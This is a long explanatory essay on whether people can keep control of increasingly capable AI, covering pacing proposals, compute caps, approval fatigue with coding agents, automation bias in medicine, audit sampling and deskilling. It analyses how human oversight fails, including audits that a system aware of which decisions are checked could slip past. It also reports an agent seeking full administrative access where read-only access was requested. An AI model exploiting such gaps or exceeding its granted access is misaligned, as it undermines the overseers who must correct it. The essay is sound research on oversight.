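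In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes MIRI's central claim. He argues that an AI with motives quite unlike a person's could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers could then use such systems to help make the next generation safe. If he is right, MIRI's argument gives much less support to the case for never building superintelligence. But the capability gap remains, because each generation would exceed the abilities of the people who have to approve it by a wider margin.

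Mowshowitz reaches MIRI's conclusion because he thinks every other way of avoiding a handover is worse or unstable. One alternative, proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is to use AI to monitor AI, so that well-aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control on the current path, and his plan requires a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

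Choosing a plan by ruling out the others is risky, because the one left may have faults of its own. A decision not to build superintelligence has to hold in every country, year after year, while better methods and cheaper chips make it easier to break. Mowshowitz may still be right that the alternatives are worse, but "stable" is a strong word for an agreement that any capable government could one day be tempted to abandon.

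### Slowing down without a ceiling

Amodei wants to limit the speed of AI development without capping AI's capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are so large, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with roughly an employee's access to the company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to pace development.

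The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model would build its successor without human help or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The effort includes moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

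Critics think these steps far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives estimates from his group's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

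| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waits of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By the same model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and all these figures are very uncertain. Amodei replies that six weeks is a long time in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can set back the company that makes it while giving the world almost no extra time. This is a reason to prefer rules that bind every company.

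The value of even a long delay in AI development depends on whether people can learn to supervise systems much more capable than they are. If they can, a few extra years might give them the time they need. Otherwise, slowing down only postpones the loss of control, and people would eventually have to stop making AI more capable to prevent it.

### Who would enforce a limit

Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be before people lost control of it. Supporters of limits can reply that countries set speed limits without knowing the speed at which a given driver will crash. But countries can adjust speed limits after studying thousands of crashes, and people might not get to study even one loss of control to superintelligence. The limit on AI would have to start low and rise slowly, and AI companies would complain, perhaps correctly, that much of the caution was unnecessary.

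A limit on computing power is easier to check than one on perplexity, since inspectors can count chips but have to trust a company to say which model it tested. Aguirre proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI, both by law and through security features built into the chips. He thinks governments could enforce the caps through the companies that make specialised AI chips, because there are only a few of them. Under his proposal, developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also have to pay for any harm, even if nobody had been negligent.

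A fixed cap on computing power weakens over time. If better methods tripled what developers could get from the same chips each year, a cap left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when it was introduced. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, despite opposition from companies that had bought chips expecting to use them.

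Amodei would let a government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving governments that power but expects bitter arguments over each decision, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. OpenAI's rule that developers prove their safeguards would face the same measurement problem.

Getting other countries to limit AI is a harder problem. Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it wants AI research to pause soon while the two governments negotiate. Amodei also favours coordination with China, alongside continued limits on chip exports, but he seems to expect much more from an American slowdown alone. Each government would want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity,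 so inspectors would probably find a large secret training run. They would be less likely to notice a new method that needed only a tenth of the chips. A government would also be more tempted to use such a method in secret if everyone else obeyed the limit, because it would then be alone in the lead.

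## Whether approval is still a decision when the AI knows more

People were approving proposals from better-informed advisers long before AI. A minister signs a plan that her officials wrote, and a company's board accepts a budget after one evening's reading. If such approvals are real decisions, people can delegate a great deal to AI and stay in control, but if they are formalities, people can give up almost all control while still signing every document. The four positions' disagreement about this is partly factual, and economists had worked out much of the logic for human organisations by the 1990s.

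### How a subordinate comes to decide

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would do serious damage, so nobody wants to pick at random. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. A boss who knows picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, for fear of choosing something worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore really decides with probability

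(1 − E) × e

Suppose the boss has the relevant information on 80% of the matters that come up, and her subordinate has it on 90%. She decides the 80%, and he decides 90% of the remaining 20%, or 18% of the total. Then suppose she replaces him with an AI system that produces 24 times as many proposals. She can study only 5% of them, while the system has the relevant information on 99%. The system decides 99% of the 95% she can't study, or 94% of the total, although her right to refuse a proposal has not changed.

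Whether she should mind depends on how far their interests agree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. Her favourite is worth B to her and the other is worth nothing, so each decision brings her, before she counts the cost of her own time,

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With B = 100, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Boss decides | Subordinate or AI decides | Value per decision if α = 1 | Value per decision if α = 0.5 |
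|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subordinate | 80% | 18% | 98 | 89 |
| AI system | 5% | 94% | 99 | 52 |

If their interests agree completely, the boss loses nothing by leaving nearly every choice to the AI. A patient who wants only to get well is in roughly this position with a good doctor. If the boss's and the AI's interests agree half the time, each decision is worth much less to her than before. But there are 24 times as many decisions, so their total value to her is still about 14 times larger, and she could miss the loss per decision if she looked only at the total.

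The result changes if bad proposals do damage. Suppose the projects the boss would have refused lose her 200 instead of bringing in nothing. If α is 0.5, accepting a proposal she hasn't studied loses her 50 on average, so she should turn down every proposal she can't study. She therefore needs to know α, but she learns about it mainly by studying proposals, which she now has little time to do.

The model also explains why sensible people check less as their advisers improve. The gain from a little more study is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With a subordinate who knows 90% of the time and shares her preference half the time, that is 0.55B. With one who knows 99% of the time and shares it 90% of the time, it is about 0.11B, a fifth as much. Urgency also reduces checking, because each day spent studying a proposal delays its benefits.

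Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run firm gives its bosses more subordinates than they can properly supervise. A boss with time to interfere discourages initiative, since subordinates have little reason to study projects if she will overrule their conclusions. This is one of the better reasons for leaving human subordinates alone, but it doesn't obviously apply to AI, which presumably doesn't need encouragement to study projects.

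An uninformed boss can still keep some power by demanding evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if she can verify it as soon as she sees it, and "soft" if she has to take it on trust. When the information is hard, she can refuse to approve anything until she has seen proof that it won't harm her, though she may still miss a better option that nobody mentioned.

### Four minutes per decision

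The length of a working day alone can produce the boss's 5%. A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and needs four minutes for each check can make 120 checks. Suppose the AI gets 1% of decisions wrong and the reviewer notices 80% of the errors in the decisions she checks.

| Decisions per day | Share checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
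| 2,400 | 5% | 24 | about 1 | about 23 |

The work grows 24-fold, while uncaught errors grow about 115-fold. The reviewer would have to finish each check in 12 seconds to look at everything. Checking everything at the old pace would take 20 reviewers, which would use up most of the leverage.

A more reliable AI is another solution. To bring uncaught errors back to 0.2 a day without extra checking, the system could make only one error in about 11,500 decisions. That may be achievable in some fields, and the results would be excellent, but the reviewer would contribute almost nothing to them. Even at the 1% error rate, removing her review would raise uncaught errors only from 23 to 24 a day.

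In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on this shortage of checking. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time. They note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, they expect verification to become the scarce resource and firms to find it profitable to use unverified work.

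For example, if the reviewer costs $60 an hour, a four-minute check costs $4. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the check has a 0.8% chance of catching an error, so it pays for itself only if an uncaught error costs the firm more than $500. If a wrong decision costs the firm $100 and its customer $5,000, the firm saves money by skipping the check, even though the check is worth far more than $4 to the firm and customer combined. The theory predicts what firms will do but doesn't measure what they do, and it assumes human checking will stay expensive even if AI helps with it, which is a separate dispute.

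### What users of coding agents approve

The best records of people approving an AI's actions come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

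But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The reasons for interrupting fit this fairly well, since the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

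An interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, though. Experienced users may have given the agent harder work, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also found that, in software its customers had built on Claude, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high because the method tends to overcount human involvement. Approving every step is easier when a task has few steps, but the lower figure means people are less involved where a mistake is likely to be harder to find.

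Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would have approved just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, someone has to insert a request that should be refused and see whether the reviewer refuses it.

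Anthropic had a research vendor ask 1,053 paid testers to approve or refuse commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command that could not run replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment and had less to lose than developers have with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real developers were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

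The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Developers usually see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted, so reviewing one looks much more like deciding. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because such a boss could also overrule the small decisions but chooses not to.

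A good plan can still include harmful steps, so it isn't sensible for people to approve the plan and then wave through the commands. In one of Anthropic's own examples, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The goal was fine, but the choice of role was dangerous, and people approve details of this kind 97% of the time.

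### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has better experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

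These figures show that experts can be misled, but not how often it happens in hospitals. No patient depended on the ratings, and a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be far worse than those in clinical use. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. The weakness seems to come more from how people take advice, as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest, than from any special deference to machines.

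Training doesn't remove it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average and the others 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

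A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had some success with warnings. It gave 72 doctors a similar test and also showed half of them ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so they helped the doctors by giving them a second source of advice to trust.

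In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Doctors who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer 64% of the time, while doctors who were right switched to an incorrect one 35% of the time. They accepted good advice more often than bad, so their approval was still partly a decision.

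The sources made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. Among doctors who had been right, 23 of 25 kept their answer when they saw nothing in the sources to support a wrong one, but only 8 of 23 did when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that information can look hard, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, when it isn't, and that a busy reader may stop checking a wrong answer if it comes with a real citation.

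Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and harm came from a pathologist adopting its error in only 12. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found them nearly indistinguishable, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments.

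*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, which specialists made with AI advice. The specialists corrected a mistake of their own in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the total harm depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. A pathologist can also look at the slide herself, while a doctor given a long written diagnosis may have to redo most of the reasoning to test it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. If so, approval is least reliable as a check where the AI has the greatest advantage in knowledge.

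### When the person has the last word

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

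The pair did well when the person was the stronger partner. In one experiment, the AI alone identified birds correctly 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, people are worst at judging an AI's advice on the tasks where they most need it, which is discouraging for oversight.

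Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since used AI agents to gather 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this may reflect other features of those experiments.

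Individual trials with doctors mostly agree. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but that doctors working with it did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

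Pooling independent judgements gives a more hopeful result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. People make such a group more accurate, but each has roughly one vote among several, and so has less control than a doctor who can overrule the AI.

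Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of control. These experiments use tasks with known answers and count every departure from them as a mistake. A loan officer who refuses a recommendation because she thinks the bank's criteria are unfair would lower her team's score while exercising the judgement people want from her. Still, the results weaken her position, because her employer has a reason to tell her to stop making changes if they usually make the measured outcome worse.

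### Rules that require a person to approve

Many governments have responded to such worries by requiring a human in the process. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Having an overseer can also make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agency and the software's maker shift the blame to that person. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

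Anthropic also opposes rules that would make people approve every action of an agent, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in less friction, but Green, a critic of the algorithms, had already reached a similar view of approval, and the test with 1,053 testers supports them both. In place of approval, Anthropic wants people to be able to watch and intervene, while Green's remedy may mean not using the system.

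### Managers who sample

One could argue that a reviewer doesn't need to check all 2,400 decisions, since no competent manager checks everything. A factory tests a few items from each batch, and a tax office audits a small share of returns. On this view, checking 5% of the decisions is enough if the reviewer chooses the right 5%.

This is correct for common errors. Over 20 working days, the reviewer with 120 checks a day examines 2,400 of 48,000 decisions. At a 1% error rate, she finds about 19 errors. If the rate doubled, she would find about 38 and notice the change within the month. She would miss most individual errors, but she could have the system corrected or withdrawn. Sampling may work better on AI than on people in one respect, because a fault in one decision is probably present in many similar ones, and an engineer can fix them all at once.

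Outside audits can also find what individual approvals miss. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not notice this pattern because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

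Sweden's MASAI trial shows how well selective attention can work. Software scored each woman's mammogram for risk, and most then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings and found no increase. They could trust the arrangement because cancers missed by the screening eventually became apparent.

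Random checks are poorly suited to rare disasters. Suppose one decision in 100,000 does catastrophic damage. At 2,400 decisions a day, that happens about once every 42 days. If the reviewer checks a random 5% of decisions and spots the problem 80% of the time when she checks a catastrophic one, she has a 4% chance of catching each disaster. On average, about 25 would happen by the time she caught one. To prevent such disasters, she needs to examine every dangerous decision beforehand.

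Checking every irreversible decision may be feasible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If the same share applied here, 19 of the 2,400 decisions would be irreversible, and checking them all would take 77 minutes. The reviewer would then have time for about 100 random checks. This is probably the best use of her day if someone can reliably identify the irreversible decisions. For Anthropic's estimate, Claude itself classified the actions.

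Sampling failures are hardest to notice when the reviewer can't recognise errors, because the less she understands, the more accurate the system looks. Suppose the AI knows so much more than she does that she notices only 5% of its errors instead of 80%. Her 2,400 monthly checks would then find about one error, and she would conclude that the system is wrong 0.05% of the time when the true rate is 1%. Random audits also deter employees from padding their expenses, because anyone who does so might be caught. They may not deter an AI in the same way, and they would be useless against a system that could tell which decisions people were going to examine.

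Reviewing a sample of the AI's work is enough when errors are frequent, do little harm and can be reversed, and when the reviewer would recognize them. Much office work and programming meet these conditions, but decisions about a country's constitution or the design of a more powerful AI mostly don't.

### Experiments that would settle it

The most direct test of whether approval is still a decision is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. Airport security already does this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. Companies and hospitals could plant errors of known seriousness in real work, with safeguards that keep them from taking effect, and record how many of them reviewers catch as the number of decisions rises. The trials so far are mostly short and use written cases or practice environments. A useful trial would run for months, cover fields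 where answers are harder to test than in software, and compare a group that approves everything with a group that spends the same hours checking a sample.

Counting how often people overrule the AI would be easier, but the result would be ambiguous. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as one way to measure real authority, but warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to refuse. A 3% rejection rate could mean that people were firmly in control because the AI had learned their wishes well, or that they had ceded nearly all control because they were approving proposals without reading them.

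Researchers could separate these cases by giving two groups of reviewers opposite aims and the same AI. For example, one group of town planners might want to protect small shops and the other to cut traffic. The researchers would not tell the AI either aim in advance. If the approved plans differed in the ways the planners wanted, the planners would still be deciding something by approving them. If both groups approved much the same plan and were satisfied with it, the AI would have made the decision.

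## Whether people keep the skill to take over, and notice when they lose it

A reviewer can catch an error only if she knows what good work looks like, and people mostly learn that by doing the work. When AI does it for them, they get less practice, and newcomers may get none. The argument that leverage strengthens control assumes that people can take back a task they have delegated, which requires that somebody still knows how to do it.

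### Ironies of Automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how automation can make the human part of a job harder. In the industrial plants and aircraft cockpits she wrote about, designers automated the easy tasks and left the operator the hard ones they couldn't work out how to automate.

The operator also had to watch the machine and take over if it failed. By then something has usually gone wrong, so he needs more skill than normal, but he has had less practice than operators had before the machine. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it overshoot and swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only been watching may perform like the novice. He then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own lack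 of practice.

Even highly motivated people can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy out numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

The operators who watched the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge thought the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have had those skills. Suppose people in some profession work for 30 years, and newcomers stop learning to do the job unaided. For the first decade, the profession would still look capable of taking over, because only about a third of the practised members would have retired by the end of it. After 30 years, all of them would have.

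One example from aviation is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

But automation can be worth having even if it makes operators much worse. Suppose the operators of a plant deal with 200 faults a year by hand and fail to recover from ten of them (5%). A new system then handles 196 and leaves the four hardest. Even if the operators, now out of practice, fail on half of those, the plant has two unrecovered faults a year instead of ten. The automation is a bad trade if one of the remaining faults can destroy the plant, or if the system breaks down for a year and the operators, who now fail half the time,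 have to handle all 200 faults.

Pilots also seem to lose less of their manual skill than Bainbridge feared. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This is discouraging for users of AI, because AI mostly takes over thinking.

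### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and had it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed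 it partly to overreliance on AI.

With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was higher than their rate without it but lower than their rate before it was introduced, although the second difference could be due to chance. If the AI did cause the fall in their unassisted rate, using it made up for only about half of that fall.

There are several reasons for doubt, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. The doctors also found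 as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Doctors who have had an unusually good few months tend to do worse afterwards, with or without AI, which may explain part of the women's larger fall.

Doctors with 28 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be more a bad habit than a lost skill, and people can usually break a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

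A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-tested measure than adenoma detection.

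| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

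Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That possibility is more reassuring for a hospital that decides to give up AI than for one whose AI fails without warning, because doctors at the second hospital would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They did the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and since they were still learning, they might have been expected to improve in that time. The AI may have held them back, or they may already have been about as good as they would get. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called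 that result a reassuring signal, but gains from three more years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

Sánchez searched the medical literature and found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Much larger studies exist, but most don't measure deskilling. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where a detection device helped doctors at all skill levels. This result supports using the device but doesn't show how well those doctors would perform if it stopped working.

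### People who are still learning

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The paper reports this gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

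The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors (a median of three per person, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them without help. They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they used the assistant.

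| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

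The people who asked only about concepts learned far more than those who had the assistant write everything, and they took only two and a half minutes longer. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more curious.

Shen and Tamkin's trial falls well short of proving that AI makes you "slower and dumber", though the programmer Sean Goedecke remarked in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof. The participants spent about an hour on a library they didn't need for their jobs, and a sensible programmer might decide not to learn one that an AI can already use. Anthropic notes in its summary of the trial that the quiz covered concepts people had used only minutes before, so it measured what they had just learned, not whether they had lost any older ability. But Shen and Tamkin expect the effect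 to be larger with agents, whose users don't have to think about what to ask.

An experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey had a similar result. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with a ChatGPT-like chatbot, another used a version, built with teachers' input, that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only its usual materials. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than the third group, while those who had received hints did about as well as the third group. Both versions used much the same AI, so the harm seems to have come from how pupils used it.

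PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most pupils using the plain chatbot just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Today's models would get nearly all of those problems right, so pupils would copy fewer mistakes but have even less reason to work anything out.

The pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the other programmers rated theirs, and some said they had been "lazy". People can evidently notice that they are failing to learn, at least over an hour, but they don't do so reliably.

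### Whether people who feel in control are in control

The sense of agency, psychologists' term for the feeling of causing what happens, often fades as machines do more. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As automation increased, people's sense of agency fell along with their actual control.

But success can also make people feel in control. In 2015 Wen, Yamashita and Asama had people steer a dot to a target by pressing keys. In one version, the computer ignored key presses that would have moved the dot the wrong way. People had less control over the dot in this version but reported a stronger sense of agency, apparently because they were doing better at the task. An AI assistant that silently corrects its user's mistakes would have much the same effect.

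People also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI. In February 2026, METR estimated that newer tools cut task time by about 18% for programmers from the original trial and about 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate was certain enough to rule out no saving. METR thought AI was probably helping more than this, because many programmers would not take part, or held back some tasks, if they might have to work without it. Programmers who feel faster with AI are probably now right. But faster tools haven't made people better at judging their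 own performance, and programmers find it harder to judge how well they understand their code than how long it took to write.

Conversations about personal matters provide more direct evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They regard a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly counted conversations that could have had such effects. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-step scale, and over 95% of the ratings checked were within one step of a human's.

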